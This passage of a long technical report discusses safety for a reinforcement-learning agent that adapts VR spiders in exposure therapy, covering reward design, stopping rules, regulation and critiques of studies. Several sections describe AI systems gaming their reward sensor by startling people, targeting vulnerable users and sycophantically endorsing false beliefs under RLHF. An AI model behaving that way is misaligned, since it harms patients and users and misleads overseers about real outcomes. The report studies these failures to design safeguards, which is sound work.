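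Later work has begun to explain when targeting occurs. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces targeting in models trained to be empathetic and contrasts it with the more common case where the model can't tell what kind of user it has. Theory predicts that the model will then optimise for an average user and, as the title suggests, this lowers the standard for endorsing anyone's behaviour. Hiding users' traits may therefore spread the harm instead of preventing it.

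*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on human preferences makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more reward than disagreeing. The standard form of this training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1/*β*), where a smaller *β* means stronger optimisation and lets the model move further from its original behaviour. The same 1-point difference raises agreement to 40% if *β* is 1, 65% if it is 0.5 and 93% if it is 0.25.

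*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on manipulation with people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. A spider study likewise needs to record whether a spider is startling or fair separately from whether it raises the reading, because neither determines the other.

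### From chatbots to a spider session

Much of this evidence does not apply directly to the spider agent. A chatbot rewarded for approval gains from every extra thumbs-up, but the spider agent loses reward when the reading goes past 7. The spider agent also can't lie, because it can change only six attributes. Its reading measures sweat rather than approval, so flattery wouldn't raise it, though startling the person could. The biggest difference is the amount of training. Williams and colleagues used at least 3,200 opening situations for each scenario, and the spider agent has fourteen trials.

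In a single session that starts with an empty table, the agent can easily find a startling spider by chance and keep using it. It is unlikely to learn that an early scare increases reward later, because it would have to go through the whole sequence several times. It could learn this if the designer trains it on simulated people or pools data from hundreds of patients.

The risk of targeting would then carry over too. The readings show who startles easily, so an agent that adapts to each person could learn to startle only those people. If it did this to 2% of patients and left their real fear 3 points below the reading, the average error over all patients would be only 0.06 points. An average that small would hide the problem, so the designer has to check individual patients.

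### A second measure outside the reward

The Alberta study collected distress ratings as well as sensor readings. Between the low phase and the high phase, the average sensor reading rose by 2.28 points with the learning agent and 0.94 with the hand-written rules. The average distress rating, out of 100, rose by 21.8 points with the agent and 15.0 with the rules. The agent's rise was 2.4 times as large as the rules' on the sensor but only about 1.45 times as large on the ratings, where the difference between the two methods was not significant.

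An agent that had partly gamed the sensor would produce this pattern. An agent that had not gamed it would also do so if people are poor at rating their own anxiety, which is the explanation Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues favour. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the ratings given while people see jumping spiders might, if they stay low while the sensor reads high.

A second measure is useful only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Heart rate is a weak check on skin conductance because a startle can raise both. A rating given afterwards in the calm landscape is a better check. A single disagreement between the rating and skin conductance means little, because skin conductance and anxiety ratings were only weakly correlated in the scream experiments. But if the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2 points across trials, its average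 over seven independent trials has a standard error of about 0.8, so a startle that added 3 points to the gap on every trial would stand out.

The designer must also avoid using the second measure to choose between versions of the agent. If it is used that way, it becomes part of the reward, and versions that game it are more likely to be chosen. OpenAI's experience suggests deciding beforehand what to do if the measures disagree. Its testers' unease was a second measure, and the company overruled it because the results on the first looked good.

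### Penalising change or ignoring it

The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the person has become jumpier. In the example with the leap, the reward for ordinary spiders is 0.75 before the scare and 1 after it. A penalty of 0.25 on every later trial cancels this gain, so the leap never increases the total reward, however long the session.

Deciding what counts as a change is the hard part. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. A penalty on any change also penalizes the agent when a patient's fear declines, which gives the agent an incentive to preserve the phobia. Allowing only the changes that would have happened anyway is often too strict, because in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy.

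*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a calculation that gives the agent no credit for such changes. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that its desired state is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily do harm. The agent then scores each action as though the delicate part had followed its natural course.

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will still be on the path after the push. Pushing then gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the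 agent takes the short path.

In the spider system, jumpiness would be the delicate part. When the agent evaluates the leap, it predicts later readings as if the person were still as calm as before. The leap then earns 0.47 once and 0.75 per trial afterward, which is always worse than earning 0.75 on every trial. The agent can still respond to jumpiness when it occurs by showing milder spiders.

This requires a response model that separates jumpiness from the effect of the current spider, and a prediction of how jumpiness would develop without the leap. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally cannot identify such effects over several steps, so the designer has to rely on a simulated person, which introduces errors.

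The method also removes only the agent's incentive to influence people, so its actions can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to make people jumpy may still show a leaping spider for the immediate reading it produces, which would shake the person just as much.

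### When change is the purpose

One objection to these remedies is that therapy is meant to change people. A patient who seeks help for a phobia wants to become less afraid, so a system that avoids influencing them would be useless.

One reply is that removing the incentive to cause a change does not forbid the change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to alter people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. With a path-specific objective, exposure can still reduce fear as a side effect. The agent also loses its incentive to favour spiders that people get used to slowly, because it predicts the same natural decline in fear whichever spider it shows. But it has no incentive to speed recovery either, so the therapist must make sure that the programme as a whole speeds recovery.

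Another reply is to allow changes the person would endorse, but it is unclear whether their wishes before or after the change should count. If the system follows the patient's initial wishes, it may lock them in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because the user approved of them when the chatbot learned the user's preferences. If only the final wishes count, any influence is acceptable as long as the person ends up approving of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in training models to promote wellbeing, since what users want in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection.

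Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Exposure therapy might fail this test. The patient who booked the session wants it, and the recovered patient may also want it a month later, but the patient facing a spider with a fear rating of 7 may want only to leave. Letting that version veto the whole treatment seems too strict, although the patient should still be able to stop the session.

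A more workable rule is for the patient and therapist to agree beforehand on the change they want and the means the agent may use. Rewarding the agent for that change makes gaming possible again. If the reward is the fall in the reading during a session, the agent can startle the patient at the start and let the reading settle from 8 to 4 without treating the fear. A better measure would be how close the patient can come to a real spider a month later, because startling the patient in the headset would not improve it.

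## Setting limits, stopping rules and human control

The reward takes effect only after the person has seen a spider, so other rules are needed to prevent the first bad fright. Several of these rules apply before the first spider appears.

### Consent and screening

In the Alberta study, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues used a questionnaire about fear of spiders to screen volunteers and excluded anyone with arachnophobia. The researchers explain that they lack therapeutic qualifications and wanted to avoid causing undue harm. Participants signed a consent form. Excluding phobic volunteers was sensible, but it meant that the researchers did not test their other safeguards on the people most likely to need them.

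Consent is harder to give when the content adapts, because nobody can tell the patient in advance which spiders will appear. The patient can instead agree to a range, after the therapist describes the most extreme spider the agent may show, the fear level it will aim for and the ways to stop. The patient should also know that the agent will show some spiders to collect data on the patient's response, even when nobody expects those spiders to help.

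Screening should check how a person responds on the sensor as well as whether they have the phobia. Someone whose skin conductance never raises the reading above 4.4 cannot trigger an automatic stop set at 8 or 10, so that person needs a stop based on something else.

### Permitted content and small steps

The Alberta agent can choose only among the 486 spiders, but these include a large, hairy, black one that jumps very close to the person. A therapist could forbid some combinations, such as spiders that both jump and come very close, which would remove 54 spiders, one ninth of the total. The program should block forbidden spiders outright. A fixed cap also limits how far the agent can escalate as the patient habituates.

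The rule of changing one attribute by one step at a time keeps each change to the spider small, but the person's fear can still rise sharply. Someone might hardly react to a walking spider and then be terrified the first time it jumps.

The rule also limits steps that make the spider milder, so if the strongest spider turns out to be too much for the person, returning to the mildest takes 220 seconds. It would be safer to limit only the steps that make the spider stronger, and let the program return to a mild spider or the calm landscape at once.

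### Random steps

With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, the chance of at least one in a 14-step session is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

or 51%. Not all of these are dangerous, because some make the spider milder. If half of them make it stronger, the chance of at least one random step upward is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or 30%.

Switching off random actions in the high phase, when a mistake matters most, would reduce the 51% to 30%. Another option is to allow random steps only towards milder spiders or ones the patient has already tolerated. But neither change makes a new agent cautious, because most of its early choices are guesses anyway.

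### Limits on intensity and total exposure

The Alberta researchers kept the sessions short partly to avoid the discomfort that virtual reality can cause. The two sessions with spiders and the calm period before each lasted 13 minutes and 20 seconds in total.

A time limit treats a minute at a fear level of 3 the same as a minute at 9. A therapist may also want to limit the time spent at or above some level, for example to two minutes in total at 8 or more. This would protect a patient who stays at 8 for most of the session without reaching a ceiling of 9. There is no established limit, and the right one probably depends on the patient and the stage of treatment.

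### When to stop automatically

In *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger warn that automated personalisation could distress or even re-traumatise people. Their system therefore stops if a participant reaches maximum anxiety. If the maximum is a reading of 10, the stop was probably never used, because the highest value they report is 8, although one of their tables contains a 9.

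A stop at 10 is also unreliable when readings are noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the program uses unrounded readings. When the person's true level is 10, half the readings fall below 10, so the rule fails to stop the program half the time. A stop at 8 would fail only about 2% of the time, because the reading would have to be more than two standard deviations too low.

The lower threshold causes many false alarms. When a person's true level is 7, which is on target, each reading has a 16% chance of being 8 or more. Over the seven readings of the high phase, the chance of at least one such reading is 1 − 0.84⁷, or about 70%, so most successful sessions would end early unnecessarily.

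Averaging reduces the false alarms but delays the stop. The last two columns of the table below show what happens when a person who has been at a steady 7 suddenly goes to 10. Errors in successive readings are independent.

| Stop when | Needless stop in seven readings at 7 | Stops at the first reading after the rise | Stops by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading is at least 10 | 1% | 50% | 75% |
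| One reading is at least 8 | 70% | 98% | over 99% |
| The last two average at least 8 | 33% | 76% | over 99% |
| The last two are both at least 8 | 13% | 16% | 96% |
| The last four average at least 8 | 7% | 31% | 84% |

Each extra reading keeps the person in extreme fear for another 20 seconds. Correlated errors would also make averaging less useful. If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 0.5 if the errors were uncorrelated.

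Perhaps the best compromise is to react in two stages. After one reading of 8 or more, the program switches to a milder spider, and after two in a row it ends the session. A person at a steady 7 would then get a milder spider about once per high phase, which does little harm, and would have a 13% chance of a needless stop. Lowering the target to 6 also helps, reducing the chance of a needless stop from 70% to 15% when the program stops at a single reading of 8.

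Stopping a session needlessly can set therapy back, because a patient who leaves at a frightening moment may conclude that only the escape kept them safe, which is the belief that exposure is meant to disprove. Unless the patient wants to leave, a session should end with a return to the calm landscape and a conversation with the therapist.

The program needs a separate rule for missing data. If an electrode slips and the reading drops to 0, the agent will respond as if the person were calm and make the spider more frightening. After an implausible drop, the program should keep the current spider or switch to a milder one until someone has checked the sensor.

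### The operator and the patient

The therapist should set the target, the permitted spiders and the stopping rule, and the agent should have no way to change them. The stopping rule should run as a separate program, so that an error in the learning code can't disable it.

During a session, the therapist needs to see the patient, the reading, the distress rating and the spider the agent plans to show next. The therapist could approve all fourteen spiders, but after clicking through thirteen harmless ones may not look closely at the fourteenth. It would be better to require approval only at important steps, such as the first jump or the first very close spider.

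The patient needs a way to stop the session that doesn't depend on the sensor or on anyone's approval. A button would do, and the program could also stop when the distress rating passes 80 out of 100. Some patients may press the button too early or wait too long, so the therapist still has to watch.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues describe their safeguards as basic and their approach to safety as early-stage. They call for human-in-the-loop control, constrained optimisation and formal verification, and say the system is not ready for wider clinical use. They plan to work with therapists, then run clinical trials with patients, and then seek certification.

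### Exploring when the limit is unknown

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a limit as well as a reward. In its standard form, the agent maximises the expected total reward subject to

expected total cost ≤ *d*

where the cost might be the number of seconds the person spends above a fear level of 8, and *d* is the amount the designer will accept. With an overshoot penalty, enough reward elsewhere can make up for a fright. A constraint rules out that trade once the expected cost reaches *d*.

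But an expected cost is an average, so an agent can meet the constraint while seriously harming a few people. If *d* is 6 seconds per session, the agent can keep one patient in ten above 8 for a minute, or one in forty for four minutes. It can also break the constraint many times while learning to satisfy it. Training on simulated people avoids exposing patients to these violations, but the agent then learns the simulated people's limits, which may differ from the patients'.

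Safe exploration tries to respect the limit during learning. The agent starts with content it has good reason to consider safe and moves outwards as its predictions improve. Suppose a response model predicts a fear level *m* for a spider, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of *s*. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 8 is at most 5% when

*m* + 1.64*s* ≤ 8

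A familiar spider with a prediction of 6.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 comes to 7.3, so the agent may show it. An untried jumping spider has a lower prediction of 6 but an uncertainty of 1.5, which brings it to 8.5, so the agent must wait. If showing similar but milder spiders reduces that uncertainty to 1, the total falls to 7.6 and the agent may show the jumping spider.

A 5% risk per spider accumulates over the session, as the risk from random actions does. If the risks are independent and all fourteen spiders are at the limit, the chance of at least one overshoot is again 51%. Keeping the risk for the whole session at 5% means limiting each spider's risk to about 0.4%, which raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.68. With an uncertainty of 0.5, the highest prediction the agent may then accept is 6.7, so it cannot aim for a target of 7. The therapist has to lower the target, raise the ceiling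 or accept more risk.

The method also needs a safe starting point. For someone with severe arachnophobia, even a small grey spider far away might be too much, and the calm landscape with no spider may be the only safe option.

### What a formal guarantee can cover

The designer could prove mathematically that the program never shows a forbidden spider, never strengthens more than one attribute at a time and always returns to the calm landscape after two readings of 8. These guarantees would hold for every patient because they concern only the program and its inputs.

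A guarantee about fear is different because it depends on the response model. Suppose the model assumes that one step never raises fear by more than 1.5 points. If fear is at 6, the next spider can raise it to at most 7.5, so the proof that fear stays below 8 is valid. But if this patient's fear rises by 3 points at the first jump, it reaches 9 even though the software has worked exactly as proved.

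The designer can test the assumption on earlier patients, but cannot establish it for a new patient from fourteen trials. A larger safety margin helps but slows progress. The guarantee also fails if the model predicts readings that do not reflect the patient's fear. Formal verification therefore can't replace the patient's stop button, though it is worth having for the stopping rule and the list of permitted spiders.

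### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban's wording.

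*Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, explains how to read the ban. It says virtual reality could make manipulation easier because it gives more control over what people see. The ban can apply even if the provider doesn't intend the harm, but it should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A spider system that a therapist uses openly with a consenting patient is therefore unlikely to fall under the ban. A shopping app that excites people until they buy things they can't afford would be much closer to being prohibited. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

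Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The Act defines it as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include data on physiological characteristics.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "emotions" broadly. Their examples of high-risk systems include a smartwatch that infers mood from heart rate and a system that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve a game. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states. A system that infers anxiety from skin conductance very probably counts as emotion recognition. Calling the reading "arousal" might not change that if the purpose is still to infer fear.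 The Commission also notes that emotion recognition has limited reliability and specificity, which matches the evidence on skin conductance.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
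| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A therapy system might fall under both of the last two rows. Once Article 14 of the Act applies, it will require human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether an agent that keeps learning from new patients would eventually meet that condition.

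Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act's transparency rules generally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Act does not cover systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory study like Alberta's would be exempt even in Europe.

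### Medical-device law in the United States

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software intended to treat a disease is generally a medical device. A spider system sold as a treatment for arachnophobia would therefore need to meet device rules. Section 520(o) excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease, so a relaxation game that makes no medical claims might be exempt.

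The closest existing category is probably computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which federal regulation 21 CFR 882.5801 places in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The category covers prescription products that supplement treatment supervised by a clinician. The manufacturer must analyse the software's hazards and provide clinical data that validate the therapy as the device delivers it, so showing that an agent can bring a reading to 7 would not be enough.

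Adaptive software also raises the question of when learning makes it a different device. Section 515C of the Act lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. An agent that learns about one patient under fixed rules is arguably working as designed. Retraining its starting table on hundreds of patients would change how it treats the next patient, so the manufacturer would probably need to include the retraining in the plan.

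## Testing whether the agent reaches the target

Before researchers can test whether an adaptive therapy cures a phobia, they need to know whether the agent brings people to the target and whether it does so by learning about them. In the Alberta experiment, the learning agent clearly beat the hand-written rules at the high target, but why it did so is much less clear.

### The Alberta experiment

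Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues recruited 11 men and 11 women without arachnophobia, aged 18 to 35, through university chat groups. Each person had one 280-second session with the agent and one with the rules, and half started with the agent. Both sessions had the same two targets, 3 and then 7, which the researchers treated as 30 and 70 on the distress scale.

They scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the target. The square root, in brackets below, shows the size of a typical miss in points.

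| Measure and target | Learning agent | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, 3 | 3.31 (1.8) | 2.63 (1.6) |
| Skin conductance, 7 | 6.82 (2.6) | 22.34 (4.7) |
| Distress rating, 30 | 367 (19) | 273 (17) |
| Distress rating, 70 | 891 (30) | 1,538 (39) |

At the high target, the agent came significantly closer than the rules on both measures. In standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores, its advantage was about 1.6 on the sensor and 0.6 on the ratings. At the low target, the rules came slightly closer on both measures. The researchers found no significant difference at that target, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the agent.

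All 22 people had higher skin conductance in the high phase than in the low phase with the agent, compared with 16 with the rules. Participants scored 57 on an anxiety questionnaire after the agent's session and 46 after the rules' session, on a scale from 20 to 80. The questionnaire had no target, so these scores show that the agent frightened people more, but not that it reached a target more accurately.

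Squared error can be low even when the person doesn't respond to the spider. A person whose reading stayed at 5 throughout would have a squared error of 4 in both phases, which is better than the agent's average of 5.1. A rating that stayed at 50 would score 400 in both phases, against the agent's average of 629. A test therefore also has to check that the reading changes when the target changes. The two targets were 4 points apart, and the average reading rose by a little over 2 points with the agent and about 1 point with the rules.

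### Were the rules able to reach 7?

The rules may have done badly because they allowed too few spiders. At a target of 7, the printed thresholds excluded any spider that was jumping, very close, large or black, which left only 96 of the 486.

The thresholds also make the two phases nearly identical. At a target of 3, the rules move every attribute toward 1 when the reading is 0 or 1, which produces a medium-sized, hairy, red spider that walks about at middle distance. At a target of 7, they move toward the same spider for any reading from 2 to 5. A participant who was seeing this spider at the end of the low phase, with a reading in that range, would have seen it unchanged for the next 140 seconds.

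The results fit this explanation. Average readings of about 1.4 in the low phase and 2.3 in the high phase would produce almost exactly the rules' two errors and the rise of about 0.9 between the phases.

The team's example log doesn't match the printed thresholds. In the log, the rules make the spider jump at a reading of 5 and then raise its movement to the maximum, which under the thresholds requires a reading below 2. The researchers say they modified the log slightly for clarity, so the mistake could be in either the log or the thresholds. If the rules could strengthen the spider whenever the reading was too low, they should have done so quickly in the high phase, and the flat readings would be hard to explain. This makes it more likely that the printed thresholds are correct, but doesn't prove it. The project page, *Personalized VR Arachnophobia Therapy Using Reinforcement Learning*,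 links to the code on GitHub, where someone could check which version ran.

If the thresholds are right, the experiment compared an agent that could use every spider with rules that could not use the strongest ones, so it would be weak evidence about the value of learning. Kritikos and colleagues' experiment showed that hand-written rules can work at a high target.

### Could the agent have learned anything?

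Fourteen trials barely touch the agent's table, so it is worth asking how well a sequence of spiders would score with no learning at all. Take two imaginary people whose readings rise evenly with each step away from the mildest spider, by 0.7 points for one and 0.4 for the other. The second person's reading never goes above 4.4. Ignoring noise and habituation, the mean squared errors at a target of 7 are:

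| Sequence | Rises 0.7 per step | Rises 0.4 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes throughout | about 18 | about 28 |
| One step stronger each time up to the medium-sized spider, then no change | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| One step stronger each time | 1.2 | 10.4 |

The agent's score of 6.82 is far better than random changes would achieve with either person. But it lies between the two people's scores for a sequence that gets stronger every 20 seconds and uses no sensor, so such a sequence might have done as well as the agent, or better. The rules' score of 22.34 is close to what stopping at the medium-sized spider would achieve with the less responsive person.

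The same arithmetic explains why the agent had no advantage at the low target. For the more responsive person, all three sequences score between 2.8 and 3.6 at a target of 3. Every method starts with the mildest spider and has time for only six changes, so the low-target phase could hardly distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Real people don't respond equally to every step, and jumping may matter much more than colour. If the agent chose every change at random, only about 41% of its sessions would include a jumping spider. Yet 19 of the 22 participants belong to groups whose most frightening spider typically jumps. The agent may have learned within a few trials that movement raises the reading.

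Another possible explanation is how the program broke ties. Many programs choose the first action on the list when estimates are equal. If the table of estimates started with zeros and locomotion came first, as it does in the researchers' table of attributes, the agent would begin by making the spider walk and then jump, before it had learned anything. The rules may also have produced some of the jumping spiders, if the example log is right. The order of spiders in each participant's log would help distinguish these explanations.

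A new study should include a third method that steadily increases the spider's intensity. According to *EDPCGRL SpiderVR in Simulation*, the team's simulation software can already run random and greedy searches as well as several kinds of reinforcement learning, but the human experiment compared the agent only with the rules. An even better comparison would be a method that raises the intensity when the reading is below the target and lowers it when the reading is above. This method takes a few lines of code, and an agent that can't outperform it has no practical advantage.

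### Two sessions with the same score

Suppose two patients each see seven spiders at a target of 7. The first patient's readings are all 5, and the second's are 7 for four spiders and 10 for the other three. Their mean squared errors are nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.9, even though the first patient was never on target and never too frightened, while the second was on target for 80 seconds and far above it for a minute.

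The first patient spends 0% of the time within a tolerance band of one point either side of the target, and the second spends 57%. Time above a ceiling shows the overshoot. The average signed error, −2 for the first patient and about +1.3 for the second, shows the direction in which each session missed. A study should report these figures for each person and fix the band and the ceiling before it starts, because the choice of band can change which method scores best.

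After a rest, the researchers should also show the last spider again several times, shuffled in with others. A spider that produced a 7 after a gradual build-up may produce only a 5 without it, and a therapist can reuse the spider next week only if it produces a similar response again. The distress ratings serve as a second measure throughout, provided nobody uses them to tune the agent.

### Replaying one person's spiders to another

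None of these measures shows whether the agent adapted to the individual or just showed everyone very frightening spiders. To distinguish the two, researchers can record the spiders the agent showed one participant and replay them to someone else in the same order and with the same timing. Both people see the same content, but in the replay it doesn't depend on the viewer's measured response.

Suppose Anna's reading rises by 1.4 points per step and Ben's by 0.7. The agent settles on a spider five steps from the mildest for Anna and one ten steps away for Ben, which gives both the target reading of 7. If they swap spiders, Anna's reading reaches the top of the scale at 10 and Ben's falls to 3.5. The average is then 6.75, close to the target, although both readings are at least 3 points off. If Anna and Ben had responded alike, swapping their spiders would have made no difference, and the agent's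 adaptation to each person would have had no benefit.

Each participant should have one adaptive session and one replay, with half the participants starting with each. Replaying a person's *own* sequence on another day instead tests whether it helps for the agent to react from moment to moment once it knows roughly what the person fears.

The pre-recorded scene in the experiment by Kritikos and colleagues was a weaker control because it was the same for everyone in the control group. The adaptive group may have seen spiders that were better suited to patients in general, as well as to each individual.

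The Alberta study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between a person's two sessions. A replay shows spiders that are as strong on average as those in the adaptive session, so the difference will probably be smaller than it was in the comparison with the rule-based method. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 90 people. The replay also keeps showing stronger spiders to someone who is already terrified, so the automatic stop and the patient's button must stay active, and the analysis must include sessions that end early.

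### Sham feedback in a flight simulator

Another way to break the link is to keep the loop running on a false signal. Josef Faller and colleagues at Columbia University did something close to this in 2019 in the original flight-simulator experiment, where a computer estimated people's arousal from EEG. According to Neuroscience News' *Neurofeedback Gets You Back In the Zone*, people in the feedback condition heard a slow artificial heartbeat that got louder as their estimated arousal rose, and they flew about 20% longer and farther before failing. The scene didn't adapt to their arousal, so they had to calm down on their own.

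For each flight, the researchers randomly assigned real feedback, sham feedback or silence. Silence alone is a poor control because hearing a heartbeat, even an inaccurate one, might remind people to relax, or they might try harder because they believe the device works. With sham feedback, they hear the same kind of sound and have the same expectations, so any advantage of real feedback over sham should come from the information in the signal.

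*Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026), which reanalyses data from 16 of these participants, reports that the sham feedback blended the true signal equally with an artificial one. If the true arousal was 80 and the artificial value 40, the heartbeat played at the loudness for 60. People in the sham condition therefore still got some useful information, so comparing them with the real condition probably understates the benefit of accurate feedback. The paper also reports that the gain of about seven seconds on the hard course was measured against silence, so it includes any effect of the sound itself. Medical Xpress' *Study demonstrates that a brain-computer interface can improve your performance* (2019) gives the original number of participants as 20, so the reanalysis covers a slightly smaller group.

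The reanalysis found no significant difference in arousal between the three conditions, either over the course of a flight or on average. The original team had concluded from pupil size and heart rate variability that the feedback reduced arousal. Natarajan and Sajda, who did the reanalysis, suggest that feedback helps people control their arousal briefly at critical moments, such as the approach to a small ring. They acknowledge that they have too little data to test this and that they could have missed small lasting shifts.

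The new arousal measure may also be insensitive to feedback. It learned from ring size, and the rings shrank on the same schedule in all three conditions. If it mostly detects how hard the task is, it will produce similar curves in each condition whether or not the feedback calms anyone.

The best quarter of flights spent about 80% of their time within an ideal arousal band, and the worst quarter about 57%. But Natarajan and Sajda derived the band from flights without full feedback and then tested it on the same flights, so some of this difference is guaranteed. They would need to test the band on new flights to find out how much of the difference remains.

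In a spider system, a sham session would feed the agent someone else's recorded readings. The agent would keep choosing spiders and updating its table, but its choices wouldn't depend on how the person in the headset responded. This tests whether the agent needs that person's real readings to succeed. The agent may show milder or stronger spiders than it would in a real session, so a sham session doesn't hold the content constant as a replay does. The agent should receive only false readings, but the safety stop should still use the real ones.

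### A decoder that marks its own work

*MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates music to bring a listener to a chosen emotional state. A neural network uses EEG to estimate the listener's valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal. A language model turns this estimate into a plan for the music, including its tempo and loudness, and a music generator follows the plan. After the listener hears the music, the system estimates their state from EEG again and sets the next target partway between that state and the goal.

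In a pilot study, for which the paper gives no number of participants, each person tried four kinds of music in random order without knowing which was which. Three of them were:

| Result | Playlist chosen by people | Music from text alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in valence, from EEG | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Distance from target arousal, from EEG | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness, rated out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.68 | 4.18 |
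| Naturalness, rated out of 5 | 4.34 | 3.89 | 4.12 |

Zhang and colleagues describe only one network that estimates emotion from EEG, so the network that drives the loop almost certainly produced the values in the first two rows as well. It is only moderately accurate. On recordings of people it had not trained on, it classified valence correctly 77% of the time and arousal 72% of the time.

Using the same network to steer the music and to score the result favours the full system. EEG electrodes also pick up muscle activity, so the network might, for example, add 0.05 to its valence estimate whenever a strong beat makes the listener nod. The full system could then drift towards music with a strong beat, and the same error would raise its score. The playlist would benefit only if its songs happened to make people nod. There is no evidence that this occurred, but the full system beat the playlist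 by only 0.04, so removing a 0.05 advantage would reverse the result.

The full system also scored slightly higher on the helpfulness ratings, which don't depend on the network. But these ratings measure whether people thought the music helped, which is not the same as a change in how they felt. To measure that change, Zhang and colleagues could have asked listeners to rate their mood before and after each piece. They did score the emotional tone of the music itself with a separate model, which they kept fixed.

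The playlist is a strong baseline because it produced more than four fifths of the full system's rise in valence without using brain activity data. Zhang and colleagues present the results as a non-clinical pilot, not as proof that the music works as therapy.

### An adaptive interviewer and an ordinary form

An adaptive system can also appear to personalise when it has learned nothing. Tamantini, Umbrico and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting virtual agent interaction style with reinforcement learning to enhance affective engagement*, tested a virtual interviewer at Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The interviewer read out a 32-item questionnaire about readiness to change habits, wording each item in a neutral or enthusiastic style. A neural network estimated the valence of the person's facial expression from a camera feed. If the average valence was at least as high as for the previous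 item, the agent counted a success for the style it had just used.

Ten people used this interviewer and ten others filled in the same questionnaire on an ordinary Google form. The groups did not differ significantly in how pleasant, exciting or controllable they found the experience. Tamantini and colleagues conclude that the adaptive interviewer was as acceptable as the form, but groups of ten are too small to rule out a noticeable difference in either direction.

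The two groups also differed in more than whether the system adapted to them. One group talked to an animated character that took about four seconds to reply, and the other clicked through a silent form. Even a large difference between their results would not have shown whether adaptation helped. A better control would be the same talking character with its styles chosen at random, or with the sequence of styles from another participant's session.

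As evidence of personalisation, Tamantini and colleagues report that the agent came to favour the enthusiastic style for three people and the neutral style for four, with no clear preference for the other three. Chance could easily produce this. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each style from that style's record so far, then uses the style with the higher draw. A neutral face has a valence of 0, so someone who keeps a neutral face throughout gives the agent a success every time, whichever style it uses, since 0 is no lower than 0. The style that gets an early lead is then more likely to be used again, which extends its lead.

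For such a person, every split of the 31 successes between the two styles is equally likely, from 31–0 to 0–31. One style gets at least twice as many successes as the other 69% of the time, although the person has shown no preference. Real faces do change, so the actual sessions were less extreme. But an agent that never received any useful feedback would produce a clear favourite in about seven people out of ten.

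The agent also favoured the neutral style more for people who scored higher on psychoticism, a personality trait linked to impulsiveness and nonconformity. This was the only significant link among the four traits tested. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result. Running the agent on recordings of people who heard only one style would show how often it finds a preference between styles where none can exist.

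### Reaching a level and losing a fear

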